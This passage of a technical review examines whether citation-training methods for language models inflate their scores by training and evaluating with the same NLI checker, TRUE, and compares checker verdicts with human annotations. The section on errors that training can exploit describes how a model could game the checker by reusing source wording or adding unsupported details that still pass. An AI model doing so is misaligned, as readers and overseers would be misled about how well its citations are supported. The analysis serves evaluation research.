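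Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences and a citation recall of $R$. The supported sentences earn $0.2\,nR$ and the others lose $0.2\,n(1-R)$. With $m$ citations and a citation precision of $P$, the same calculation applies to precision, so the whole citation reward is

$$
0.2\,n\,(2R-1) \;+\; 0.2\,m\,(2P-1).
$$

For the lighthouse answer, each term comes to 0.2, which gives the total of 0.4 worked out earlier.

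For answers with a given number of sentences and citations, a higher reward means only a higher ALCE score. The only difference is that the reward adds up verdicts while the metric averages them. At a recall of 80%, a five-sentence answer receives 0.6 for recall and a ten-sentence answer receives 1.2, although ALCE scores them equally. Below 50%, extra sentences lower the reward.

Training had three stages. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate cited answers written by ChatGPT. They then used rejection sampling. At each sentence, they generated two continuations for each of eight partial answers and kept the eight of the sixteen with the highest combined reward. The best finished answer became a training example. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they replaced TRUE with AttrScore, a smaller NLI model, to save computation.

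The results make it possible to see how much of the improvement came after the checker entered training:

| Stage | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with examples in the prompt | 14.1 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| After rejection sampling | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

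Recall on ASQA rose by 64 points, of which 61 came from imitating ChatGPT, before the citation rewards were in use, and three came from training on the checkers' verdicts. The rewards mattered more for precision, which rose after the imitation stage by eight points on ASQA and almost 15 on ELI5. The concern about circular evaluation therefore applies to these later gains, not to the large difference between the untrained and the finished model.

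The researchers also tested leaving out parts of the reward. In models trained on one dataset at a time with rejection sampling, ASQA recall was 77.7% with the full reward, 79.4% with only the citation rewards and 49.5% with only the reward for correct answers. The models clearly respond to the citation reward, but TRUE's score cannot show whether they learned to cite better or learned what TRUE accepts.

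### START: from 23.5 to 80.0 in three rounds

START trains Llama 2 13B without an outside teacher. The model first writes answers to questions from memory and splits them into claims. It then writes artificial documents around random groups of those claims, so the correct citation for each claim is known in advance. TRUE rated 92.3% of the statements in the resulting data as fully supported. A short warm-up on a fifth of this data teaches the model the basic format.

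Three rounds of self-improvement follow. In each one, the model writes several answers to every question and the researchers score them in three ways. Attributability is the share of statements that TRUE finds supported by their cited documents, which is ALCE's citation recall for a single answer. Comprehensiveness is the share of claims in the original answer that the new one entails. Robustness compares the probability of the answer when the model sees only the relevant documents with its probability when irrelevant ones are mixed in. A value close to 1 means that the irrelevant documents made little difference. The reward is

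$$
\text{reward} = \mathbb{1}[\text{attributability} = 1] \times \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{\text{robustness}}.
$$

The first factor is 1 if TRUE passes every statement and 0 otherwise, so one rejected statement gives the whole answer a zero, however complete it is.

Such a strict rule removes many bad answers. If the earlier checker, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2, makes independent errors, a fully supported four-sentence answer passes 66% of the time. That falls to 15% if one of the four sentences is unsupported and 3% if two are. The rule gives much less protection if errors depend on the kind of sentence.

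The model first trains on the top-ranked answer to each question. It then trains with DPO on pairs that match this answer with a weaker one, which has either good citations but poor coverage or good coverage but poor citations. TRUE's verdicts therefore influence both which answers the model imitates and which it learns to avoid.

| | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA citation F1 without preference pairs | Share of sampled answers passing the filter for the next round |
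|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 23.5 | – | 42.5% |
| After round 1 | 72.0 | 44.6 | 90.2% |
| After round 2 | 78.5 | 52.2 | 95.9% |
| After round 3 | 80.0 | 57.0 | – |

The first round accounts for 48.5 of the 56.5 points. Without the preference pairs, the model reaches only 57.0 after three rounds. By the third round, almost every sampled answer passes the TRUE filter, and the score rises by only 1.5 points.

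The starting figure of 23.5 makes the improvement look larger than it would against a more ordinary baseline. The same Llama 2 13B scored 38.9 with a few examples in its prompt and no training. The gain from there is still very large, at 41 points, and human raters also placed START ahead of the four systems they compared it with. But the automatic scores provide little independent confirmation, because TRUE checked the synthetic data, selected the training answers and scored the finished model.

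### Degrees of overlap

The overlap between training and scoring is greatest when the same model applies the same formula in both, as in START, AGREE and the rejection-sampling stage of fine-grained rewards. Any repeatable mistake that TRUE makes about a statement in training will also appear in the evaluation. A3 probably belongs in this group, although its threshold gives the model less detailed feedback than a reward that ranks every candidate.

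The training and scoring checkers overlap less closely in the reinforcement-learning stage of fine-grained rewards. AttrScore is a different model from TRUE, but both descend from Google's T5 and both are used with ALCE's formulas. Some of TRUE's individual errors will not recur in AttrScore, but any flaw in the formulas will, such as the rule that a citation giving only partial support can count for nothing.

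Two checkers trained on the same data can also have similar blind spots. A new NLI model trained on the same datasets as TRUE would probably make some of the same mistakes, even with a completely different architecture. None of the seven methods is a clear example of this, but the possibility matters when choosing a held-out checker.

APO and FRONT share little with their scorer, TRUE, beyond the question of whether a passage supports a statement. According to the START paper by Huang, Feng and colleagues, the earlier system Self-RAG learned from about 146,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. FRONT's checker learned from human labels and recognizes partial support, which TRUE does not. A model trained with these checkers might still learn to satisfy them in ways that also satisfy TRUE, but it had no direct opportunity to learn TRUE's mistakes.

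Trust-Align is less clear about its checker. Song and colleagues define their citation measures with ALCE's formulas and "an NLI model". They name TRUE when describing one of their baselines, so they probably used TRUE for the measures as well. A checker shared between training and scoring would mainly affect the rejected answer in each pair, because the preferred answers come from known claims and GPT-4.

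In reinforcement learning for research agents, the checker is often a prompted LLM judge. The citation rewards in Shao and colleagues' DR Tulu and in *DEEPRUBRIC* depend on both a general-purpose model and written instructions. An evaluation that replaced only one of these would still overlap with training. For example, a new judge that kept *DEEPRUBRIC*'s lenient definition of full support would be just as lenient about missing details, so its agreement with the original judge would not show that a stricter reader would accept the citation.

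### Does training on TRUE lead to a higher rank?

If training and scoring with the same checker were the main cause of high scores, methods that trained with TRUE should rank above those that did not. Five of the methods have TRUE scores for the same base model, Llama 2 13B. FRONT's scores come from its own paper, and the other four methods' scores come from the START paper.

| Method | TRUE used in training | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 |
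|---|---|---|---|
| START | Yes | 80.0 | 65.6 |
| FRONT | No | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| Fine-grained rewards | Yes | 74.1 | 54.5 |
| APO | No | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| AGREE | Yes | 65.4 | 18.4 |

Methods that trained on TRUE and methods that did not are mixed together in the ranking. FRONT beats two of the three methods that trained on TRUE, and AGREE comes last even though all its training citations were selected using TRUE. A method can therefore score high on TRUE without training on it, which is evidence against the view that these scores mostly reflect a model's exposure to the checker.

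The comparison is too rough to show whether sharing a checker inflates a particular gain. The methods differ in their questions, training data and number of stages. START's training questions came from a collection based on ELI5, which may help explain its lead on that dataset. The same method's scores also vary between papers. Self-RAG's citation F1 on ELI5 is 21.6 in the START paper and 34.7 in the FRONT paper, a difference larger than START's lead over FRONT on either dataset.

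Using the checker to choose citations is not enough to produce a high score. Ye and colleagues tested a method in which Llama 2 13B answered ASQA questions from memory, and the method then used TRUE to find the best passage to cite. Recall was 33.6%, compared with 38.2% when the same model read the passages first and chose its own citations. TRUE could not find support for claims that were not in the passages. To score well, a model has to change what it writes, and training on TRUE's verdicts can cause that change.

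### Why researchers share a checker, and what they concede

Ye and colleagues say they chose TRUE because they considered it the best available NLI model for the task, other researchers commonly used it, and Gao and colleagues had found that its scores agreed well with human judgments. The last reason is weaker for a model trained on TRUE's outputs, because Gao and colleagues measured that agreement on answers from models that had not been trained this way.

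Using TRUE as a common scorer makes results easier to compare across papers. In the START paper, Huang, Feng and colleagues took the scores for Self-RAG, AGREE and APO directly from earlier publications, which would have made little sense if each team had used its own scorer. Comparability is a good reason to score with TRUE but not to train with it, as APO and FRONT show.

Convenience is a better explanation for using TRUE in training. Anyone who plans to report ALCE scores already has the checker running and needs no further labels. An alternative takes extra work, but not necessarily much. For FRONT, Huang, Feng and colleagues reused human labels that another team had published, fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model and labelled 100 examples themselves to set the threshold. Convenience can also favor a different checker. Reinforcement learning requires so many verdicts that Huang and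 colleagues replaced TRUE with a smaller checker, which happened to reduce the overlap between training and scoring.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge parts of the problem in AGREE's limitations section. They write that the quality of the citations depends on the NLI model. Because TRUE has trouble recognizing partial support, they expect that the trained model may favour citations that give full support. They add that their evaluation, like those in earlier work, is "limited by the capabilities of the NLI model". They list these limitations separately and do not discuss how they combine. If TRUE's weakness with partial support affects the model's training, an evaluation that uses TRUE is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

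Huang, Feng and colleagues likewise say that the NLI model's performance significantly affects the quality of START's output. They propose that future systems draw the training signal from the language model itself. This would remove TRUE from training, so it could serve as a held-out scorer, although their stated aim is to avoid relying on outside judgment. They also give TRUE's difficulty with partial support as a reason for adding a human evaluation.

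Huang and colleagues discuss a similar problem for correctness but not for citations. On ELI5, their reward and metric rely on the same three claims, which may omit important parts of the reference answer. They warn that the training objective and the metric can therefore diverge from actual correctness. The same concern applies to their citation scores, where the reward and the metric also share a single imperfect standard.

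## How well checkers agree with people before anyone trains against them

Gao and colleagues found that TRUE and human readers agreed on whether the citations gave full support for 85% of statements. Ye and colleagues cited this agreement as one reason for training with TRUE. Later studies, using other answers and other checkers, found that error rates vary widely with the text being checked, which matters here because training changes that text.

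### ALCE's human evaluation

Gao and colleagues sampled 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5 and hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The answers came from ChatGPT, from ChatGPT with TRUE choosing the best of four drafts, and from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. For recall, annotators read a statement with all its cited passages and decided whether the passages fully supported it. For precision, they rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support.

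TRUE matched the annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The published figures are enough to work out TRUE's two error rates for recall. TRUE flagged 82.3% of the statements that annotators found unsupported, so its false-pass rate was 17.7%. Of all the statements it flagged, 84.2% were unsupported. If $u$ is the share of unsupported statements, TRUE flagged $0.823u/0.842 = 0.977u$ in total, of which $0.154u$ were mistakes. It also wrongly passed $0.177u$. Together these errors make up the 14.9% of judgments on which TRUE and the annotators disagreed:

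$$
(0.154 + 0.177)\,u = 0.149, \qquad u \approx 0.45.
$$

TRUE therefore wrongly rejected about 7% of all statements. Since 55% of all statements had support, its hit rate was about 0.87. These rates imply a kappa of 0.698, which matches the published value. They are close to those of the imaginary checker in the earlier examples, which had a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2.

But these are averages over three systems and two datasets, and they predict the individual scores badly. The last column below shows the result of applying them to the human figures.

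| System and dataset | Recall according to people | Recall according to TRUE | Recall predicted from average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ASQA | 74.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four, ASQA | 79.3 | 83.9 | 73.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, ASQA | 51.6 | 50.3 | 53.7 |
| ChatGPT, ELI5 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
| ChatGPT, best of four, ELI5 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, ELI5 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 27.0 |

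Differences of a few points could be noise in a sample this small, but the two largest probably are not. Vicuna's score on ELI5 is 13 points below the prediction, perhaps because many of its sentences had no citations, so TRUE could not pass them by mistake. The best-of-four answers on ASQA score 11 points above the prediction, as one would expect if selecting with TRUE favoured answers that it scores too highly. Gao and colleagues included these answers in the human evaluation because they suspected that selection might bias the automatic score.

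TRUE ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators did on both datasets. This is good evidence for using TRUE to compare systems as different as ChatGPT and Vicuna, but none of the three had been trained on its outputs.

Agreement on precision was lower mainly because of partial support. Of the citations that TRUE marked as irrelevant, annotators considered about a third useful.

NLI models can have lower error rates on easier tasks. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, used an NLI model to recognise answers that matched a known correct answer. After three volunteers had checked 100 examples each, they reported a false-positive rate of 2.65% and a false-negative rate of 6.19%. These figures do not show how accurate the model is on citations, although the paper also used an NLI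 model to score citation recall. Both figures seem to be shares of all answers, because overall accuracy was 91.3%. If they were error rates among the wrong and the right answers separately, accuracy would have been at least 93.8%.

### Ratings that cover more than support

Agreement looks much weaker in *CiteEval*. Three annotators rated the quality of each statement's citations from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The 1,000 test answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The questions came from ASQA, ELI5 and MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches.

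The table gives the Pearson correlation between each of three metrics and these ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. AutoAIS recall is the same measure as ALCE's citation recall. For LQAC recall, GPT-4o answers a similar question about support.

| Metric | By statement | By answer | By statement, cited only | By answer, cited only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
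| AutoAIS recall | 0.409 | 0.223 | 0.227 | 0.119 |
| LQAC recall | 0.607 | 0.526 | 0.329 | 0.338 |
| *CiteEval*'s own metric | 0.731 | 0.668 | 0.469 | 0.502 |

AutoAIS and the annotators differ partly because the rating guidelines also penalise redundant citations and weak sources, even when they support the statement. In one example, an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script that supports the statement, but a physics book would be a better source. About 43% of the annotators' suggested edits dealt with redundancy, source quality or credibility, and the rest with missing evidence or irrelevant citations.

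The rating scale explains little of AutoAIS's weak correlation with annotators' ratings. Annotators gave the top grade to 62% of statements, which leaves little variation for a metric to track. But with the published spread of ratings, a yes-or-no checker that passed exactly the top-rated statements would still have a correlation of about 0.8, twice what AutoAIS achieved. LQAC also measures support rather than the quality of sources, and its figures are higher, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from the checker's mistakes.

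*CiteEval*'s own metric had an advantage in this comparison because its prompt contains the annotators' rating guidelines, and the researchers fitted part of the metric to human ratings of 200 other answers. Its lead over AutoAIS is better evidence of how well a judge can do when people design it for a particular set of ratings than of how badly AutoAIS judges support.

The last two columns matter most for training. They leave out statements without citations, which are easy to judge because AutoAIS fails them and annotators also rate them poorly. Without these cases, AutoAIS's correlation falls by almost half. Many base models in citation research cite very little at first, so early in training a checker mostly has to recognise whether a citation is there. Once the model cites every sentence, further progress depends on telling good citations from bad ones, which is where the checker agrees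 with people least.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five newer checkers: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three smaller open models from the MiniCheck series. They used LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They split one dataset into its four parts, which made 14 datasets in total. They did not test TRUE, so the study is evidence about checkers in general, not about TRUE's own error rates.

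The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate $s$ and the share of unsupported statements that the checker catches, $1-f$. Balanced accuracy determines Youden's index, since

$$
s - f = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1.
$$

The two best checkers, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, each averaged about 77%, which gives an index of about 0.54. If their error rates stayed constant, the gain they measured would be little more than half the real gain.

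Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but different values of $s$ and $f$. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers from GPT-4 and Bing Chat, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported statements ($s$) and 47% of unsupported ones ($f$), while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 53% and 33%. If half of a model's statements were supported, GPT-4-turbo would give it a score of about 58% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 43%. Leung and colleagues compared judges in 2026 and also found that some leaned toward passing statements and others toward failing them, so the problem persists in newer models.

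The same checker's error rates also varied by dataset. GPT-4-turbo's false-pass rate ranged from 14.5% on statements by ChatGPT to 71.2% on news summaries by older models. ClaimVerify, a dataset of answers from AI search engines such as Bing Chat and Perplexity, is the closest to citation training. GPT-4-turbo passed 46.7% of its unsupported statements, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 36.0%.

A checker's errors on single statements add up when it judges a whole answer. People found at least one unsupported statement in 49% of one system's interview summaries. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of them, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, flagged 79%. START's all-or-nothing reward also applies to whole answers.

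A checker's error rate can depend on how capable the writing model is. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the lowest rate of unsupported statements among the smaller systems by 7.3 points, and the lowest rate among the larger systems by 0.8 points. If training makes a small model write more like a large one, a similar drop in overestimation could make the measured gain larger than the real one. However, Godbole and Jia compared separate models and did not follow one through training.

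The study also found that when human labels showed one system was significantly better than another, no checker significantly favoured the worse one. The checkers' ranking mistakes, which affected 26% of pairs for GPT-4-turbo and 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, were about whether a difference was significant. Most pairs were close, which made the test hard. For models that have not trained on a checker's verdicts, a clear difference in its scores is therefore likely to identify the better model, even if the size of the difference is wrong.

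### Copied wording and scattered evidence

Some of the errors were related to how much of a statement's wording came from its source. Godbole and Jia measured this overlap as the share of the statement's two-word sequences that also appear in the source. All five checkers too often accepted unsupported statements with high overlap, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. They also too often rejected supported statements that used different words from the source.

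For the lighthouse, a high-overlap error might be "The coastguard switched off Harrow lighthouse in 1995, before a storm wrecked the lamp." It changes one word of passage D, which reverses the order of events. A careful reader would reject it, but a checker that relies on shared wording could easily pass it.

Checkers with short input limits split a long document into chunks, judge the statement against each one and keep the highest score. They may therefore reject a supported statement that combines facts from two distant chunks. Godbole and Jia tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with and without splitting on WiCE, a dataset of statements from Wikipedia. Splitting raised the share of supported statements that the model rejected from 15.7% to 35.7%. This problem is mostly absent with ALCE's short passages, but it may arise with research agents that cite whole web pages.

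Some apparent mistakes may come from the human labels. Godbole and Jia warn that their analysis assumes accurate labels with little ambiguity. They also point to *AttributionBench* (2024), another benchmark that combines human-labelled datasets. Its error analysis found that checkers had trouble with nuanced claims, and that a major source of error was that the annotators and the checker had different information. In those cases, the checker's verdict may be reasonable for the text it received, and supplying the missing text would help more than replacing the checker. Either way, a model in training receives a reward that differs from what a reader would conclude.

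### Partial support

Neither verdict from a yes-or-no checker fits a citation that supports half of a statement. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested nine automatic metrics on 12,681 statement-citation pairs from AI search engines. People had labelled 52% of the pairs as full support, 11% as partial and 36% as none. The researchers divided the cited web pages into chunks of up to 150 words. They used the probability that TRUE, which they call AutoAIS, would output "1" as its score.

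TRUE agreed with people better than any other metric, with a correlation of 0.638. That is well above the 0.409 in *CiteEval*, probably in part because these labels cover only support and the answers included many more bad citations. Two versions of a GPT-3.5 judge performed close to chance, so prompting a language model did not always improve on an NLI model in 2024.

The researchers also tested how well each metric separated two kinds of citation at a time. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen better citation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen worse one, so guessing would give 50%. TRUE reached 92.6% for separating full support from no support, 82.3% for full from partial, and 73.9% for partial from none.

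In almost one comparison in five, a partly supported statement scored higher than a fully supported one, so a model trained on these scores could often add an unsupported detail to a supported sentence without lowering its reward. In about one comparison in four, an unsupported statement scored higher than a partly supported one, so the reward only weakly encourages the model to find evidence for at least part of a claim.

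Zhang and colleagues also describe individual errors by TRUE. One statement listed wrist splints, anti-inflammatory medication and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. The cited text mentioned surgery and nonsurgical treatment in general, but not splints or medication. Annotators labelled it as no support, while TRUE gave it 0.52, just over halfway. TRUE gave only 0.055 to a fully supported statement about performance-enhancing drugs, where the source said "the same drugs" without naming them.

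Adding partial support as a third verdict, alongside yes and no, is difficult. Gao and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to recognise it and got poor results. Stronger judges may do better, but the definition of partial support would still have to match what readers accept.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

Rejection sampling and preference pairs depend on comparing answers to the same question, and a checker's overall agreement with people is weak evidence of how well it makes those comparisons. Landesberg shows why in the best-of-four study described earlier. GPT-5, judging answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, achieved only 21% of the possible improvement.

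Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so overall agreement depended mostly on the prompts. The judge picked the best of the four responses only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Ties made the problem worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and about two thirds of its comparisons between similar responses were ties. When it saw two responses together and had to pick the better one, it achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% when it scored the responses in the same pairs separately. Both figures are inflated because some pairs included a deliberately bad response.

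The study covers general chat, not citations, and did not train a model on the judge's choices. But citation checkers share some of the same features. Under ALCE's rules, the recall of a four-sentence answer can take only five values, so ties between drafts must be common. Another part of the reward, or chance, then decides which draft becomes the training example. These ties weaken the training signal without teaching the model anything about the checker's mistakes.

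ALCE's agreement figures may be higher because they pool groups of answers that differ widely in quality, with the share of statements people found supported ranging from 13% to 79%. A checker could get part of its kappa from giving low scores to Vicuna's citations on ELI5, which are usually bad, without being good at choosing between two ChatGPT drafts. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-four test, human ratings rose too, which shows that TRUE has some skill at such choices.

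When Zhang and colleagues used their metrics to rank passages by how well they supported a statement, two simpler measures of text similarity did better than TRUE. They suggest that irrelevant passages in the pool make entailment models such as TRUE less accurate. AGREE relies on TRUE to choose passages.

### Errors that training can exploit

Of the errors described above, leniency towards copied wording is probably the easiest for a model to exploit, because language models can easily reuse a passage's words and the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested made this mistake across several kinds of text. A model could probably also exploit checkers by adding unsupported details to a supported sentence, or by listing plausible items on the source's topic, like the carpal tunnel treatments.

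A checker that wrongly rejects statements gives the model a different incentive. If it rejects sentences that combine distant facts or depend on an unstated reference, the model can learn to write short sentences that name everything in full. Readers may find these sentences easier to verify, but they lose answers that combine several sources.

Agreement measured before training may not hold after these changes, because it is an average over a particular mix of statements. Suppose a checker passes half of the unsupported statements that copy their source's wording and 10% of the other unsupported statements. If a quarter of the starting model's unsupported statements are copies, the false-pass rate is 20%. If training raises that share to three quarters, the rate rises to 40%, even though the checker's accuracy on each kind of statement has not changed. If the checker also passes 90% of supported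 statements, and training raises the share of statements that are truly supported from 50% to 60%, the score rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 15 points when the real gain is 10.

In this example, the checker's overall agreement with people falls only from 85% to 78%. A reader who saw only the 78% figure would probably still consider the checker reliable. The change is much clearer in the false-pass rate, which doubles.

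The mix of statements can also become easier to check. If a model learns to write simple statements, each with one clear source, the checker may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Studies of models not trained against a checker can identify the kinds of statements to look for, but not how common they will be after training. Godbole and Jia advise researchers who report that one system makes fewer unsupported claims than another to validate the checker on statements from both. For a training method, this means validating it on statements from the model before and after training.

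## Human re-annotation of trained models

Human annotators found START's citations better than those of the four systems they compared it with, so training on TRUE's outputs can produce a real improvement. For the fine-grained rewards model, which was also trained on TRUE, the same annotators found a much smaller advantage than TRUE's scores indicated. Both results come from 30 answers per system, which is enough to confirm a large improvement but too few to show how much the shared checker inflated it.

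### START's human evaluation

To evaluate START, Huang, Feng and colleagues recruited two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree. The annotators read ten answers per system from each of ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They rated each statement as fully, partially or not supported by its citations, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for comprehensiveness.

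Four of the five systems start from Llama 2 13B: START, the fine-grained rewards model, Self-RAG and a distilled model. The fifth is ChatGPT with examples in its prompt. The distilled model learned from cited answers that the larger Llama 3 70B wrote from START's synthetic questions and documents. It is a useful control because it shares START's base model and source of training questions, and the paper mentions no checker in its training.

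The last column below averages TRUE's citation recall over the full test sets of the same three datasets.

| System | TRUE used in training | Full support (people) | Partial support (people) | No support (people) | Recall (TRUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | Yes | 76.2% | 18.3% | 5.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT | No | 68.5% | 22.1% | 9.4% | – |
| Fine-grained rewards | Yes | 58.4% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 52.0% |
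| Distilled from Llama 3 70B | No | 54.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 39.2% |
| Self-RAG | No | 45.7% | 27.5% | 26.8% | 40.8% |

TRUE scored all four trained models 5 to 15 points lower than people did. It scored START 10 points lower, so it did not overstate how well START cites, even after three rounds of training on TRUE's outputs.

START's high rating did not come from saying very little, since the annotators also gave it 4.6 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, the highest of the five systems. It scored 3.5 for correctness, just behind ChatGPT's 3.6. The fine-grained rewards model scored 2.8 for comprehensiveness and 2.5 for correctness.

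### Leads over the control

A model's gain can be inflated even when its score is low, so the differences between systems matter more than the scores themselves. This table compares the other three trained models with the distilled model.

| Lead over the distilled model | According to TRUE | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| START | 27.0 points | 21.6 points |
| Fine-grained rewards | 12.9 points | 3.8 points |
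| Self-RAG | 1.7 points | −8.9 points |

Human annotators confirmed four fifths of the lead that START had when scored by TRUE, but less than a third of the fine-grained rewards model's lead. TRUE exaggerated both leads, which is what circular evaluation would produce, since both models trained on TRUE. A checker with the same error rates for every model would have understated the leads.

But training on TRUE cannot explain the largest of the three disagreements, which concerns Self-RAG, because Self-RAG did not train on TRUE. It scored slightly ahead of the distilled model on TRUE but well behind it in human ratings, and the two margins differ by 10.6 points.

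A more likely explanation is the control, the distilled model. TRUE scored it 15 points below the human figure, the largest shortfall of the four models. If TRUE scores the distilled model's answers unusually low, it will exaggerate every other model's lead over it, however the other model was trained. With Self-RAG as the baseline instead, TRUE understates the leads of both START and the fine-grained rewards model. START leads by 25.4 points according to TRUE and 30.5 according to people, and the fine-grained rewards model leads by 11.2 and 12.7 points.

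These figures may still be somewhat inflated. With the error rates from Gao and colleagues' study, TRUE's hit rate minus its false-pass rate is about 0.69. A real lead of 30.5 points should then appear as about 21 points, four fewer than the lead measured with TRUE. For the fine-grained rewards model, the excess is about two points. Both excesses are small enough to be due to chance.

The fine-grained rewards model also scores slightly ahead of ChatGPT under TRUE but ten points behind it when people do the rating. In the START paper, the model's recall under TRUE is 73.5% on ASQA and 53.1% on ELI5. In the paper on FRONT, Huang, Feng and colleagues report 72.8% and 49.4% for ChatGPT. However, the two papers used different versions of ChatGPT. The human ratings also include StrategyQA, where the fine-grained rewards model scored only 29.5% under TRUE, so weak answers on that dataset could account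 for part of the reversal.

### How much 30 answers can show

The START paper does not give the number of statements in the 30 answers. If the answers averaged four statements each, the annotators rated about 120 statements per system. If those statements were independent, the 95% margin of error on START's 21.6-point lead over the distilled model would be about 12 points. Statements from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together, which might widen the margin to 16 points, but the lead would still be statistically significant.

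The other comparisons are much less certain. The fine-grained rewards model's lead of 3.8 points has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the human ratings are compatible with both no lead and the 12.9-point lead measured with TRUE. Self-RAG's change of sign could also be due to chance. START's lead over ChatGPT is 7.7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The paper reports this lead as a relative improvement of 11.24%.

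The paper does not report an agreement figure for the two annotators or whether they knew which system had written each answer. If they knew, they might have favoured the new method.

The TRUE scores and the human ratings may not be for exactly the same models either. Huang, Feng and colleagues retrained the fine-grained rewards model with the original code, but they took Self-RAG's automatic scores from earlier papers. Self-RAG's average would be 44.4% instead of 40.8% with the FRONT paper's recall figures for ASQA and ELI5.

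The annotators did not rate START before its self-improvement rounds, so their ratings do not measure its real gain directly. As scored by TRUE, average recall rose 52 points, from 14.2% after the warm-up to 66.2%. TRUE's score for the finished model was ten points too low. If its score for the early model was also ten points too low, the real gain was 52 points. If that score was 15 points too low, as it was for the distilled model, the real gain was about 47 points. If it was correct, perhaps because missing citations are easy to recognise, the real gain was 62 points. These estimates are rough, but the gain is large in all three cases.

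### What other papers asked people to judge

Human evaluations of the other methods mostly measure different things. For A3, Wang and colleagues asked three undergraduates to judge 100 examples from their training dataset, not answers from the trained model. The students found that 84% were relevant to the question and that 78% gave enough evidence to validate the answer. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72, indicating fairly good agreement.

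Wang and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that the dataset is high quality. The figures also give a rare view of a checker's mistakes inside a training set. The paper does not state that the 100 examples came from the data that TRUE had filtered, but they probably did. If so, people rejected about 22% of the examples that TRUE had approved, with a 95% interval from 15% to 31%. For comparison, in the earlier filtering example, where the checker passed a fifth of unsupported statements, 18% of the statements it kept were unsupported.

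At a rate of 22%, about 2,900 of the 13,225 Wikipedia examples would lack enough evidence. The share of unsupported *statements* could be lower, because a reader may reject a whole example over one weak statement. The evaluation does not show whether the trained model learned to reproduce these examples, and TRUE could not easily show this because it had already classified them as supported.

FRONT copies quotations from its sources before it writes an answer. Four annotators rated these quotations, with two judging each response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found that 94% of the quotations on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the cited document. They rated the quotations' helpfulness between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82. A genuine quotation makes a citation easier to check, but the sentence that follows may still misstate it. The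 ratings therefore don't show how many of FRONT's statements its citations support.

For APO, Li and colleagues reviewed 50 ASQA answers in which TRUE had detected errors. They classified 48.4% of the errors as fabrication, where the model wrote something its sources did not contain. Another 26.4% were wrong attributions, 18.7% were omissions and 6.5% were faulty combinations of several sources. Some fabrications arose because a retrieved document broke off mid-text and the model continued it.

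TRUE may have missed an improvement involving the faulty combinations. APO's training pairs included deliberate errors of this type. When Li and colleagues left those pairs out, citation F1 as measured by TRUE stayed at 71.2, so the pairs seemed to contribute nothing. They write that human evaluation nevertheless showed a benefit. If so, the checker understated a gain, but the evidence is weak because they give no human scores comparing training with and without the pairs.

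The remaining papers provide less human evidence. The Trust-Align paper reports no human evaluation in its main text, and the AGREE paper reports none for citations. The fine-grained rewards paper classifies the errors in 30 answers but does not estimate a rate of support. START's evaluation is therefore the most useful of the seven for judging a trained model's citations, although it is small.

### What people should label

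Human annotation is independent of the checker only if annotators apply their own standard of support. This matters particularly for research agents trained with an LLM judge, because annotators could simply follow the judge's instructions. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge rates a statement as partially supported when more than half of it has support, even if a small part contradicts the source. Annotators who used the same definition would agree with the judge about such statements, but a reader who relied on the contradicted part would be misled. Rashkin and colleagues' test, whether "According to *P*, *s*" holds, is a better standard because no judge's prompt defines it.

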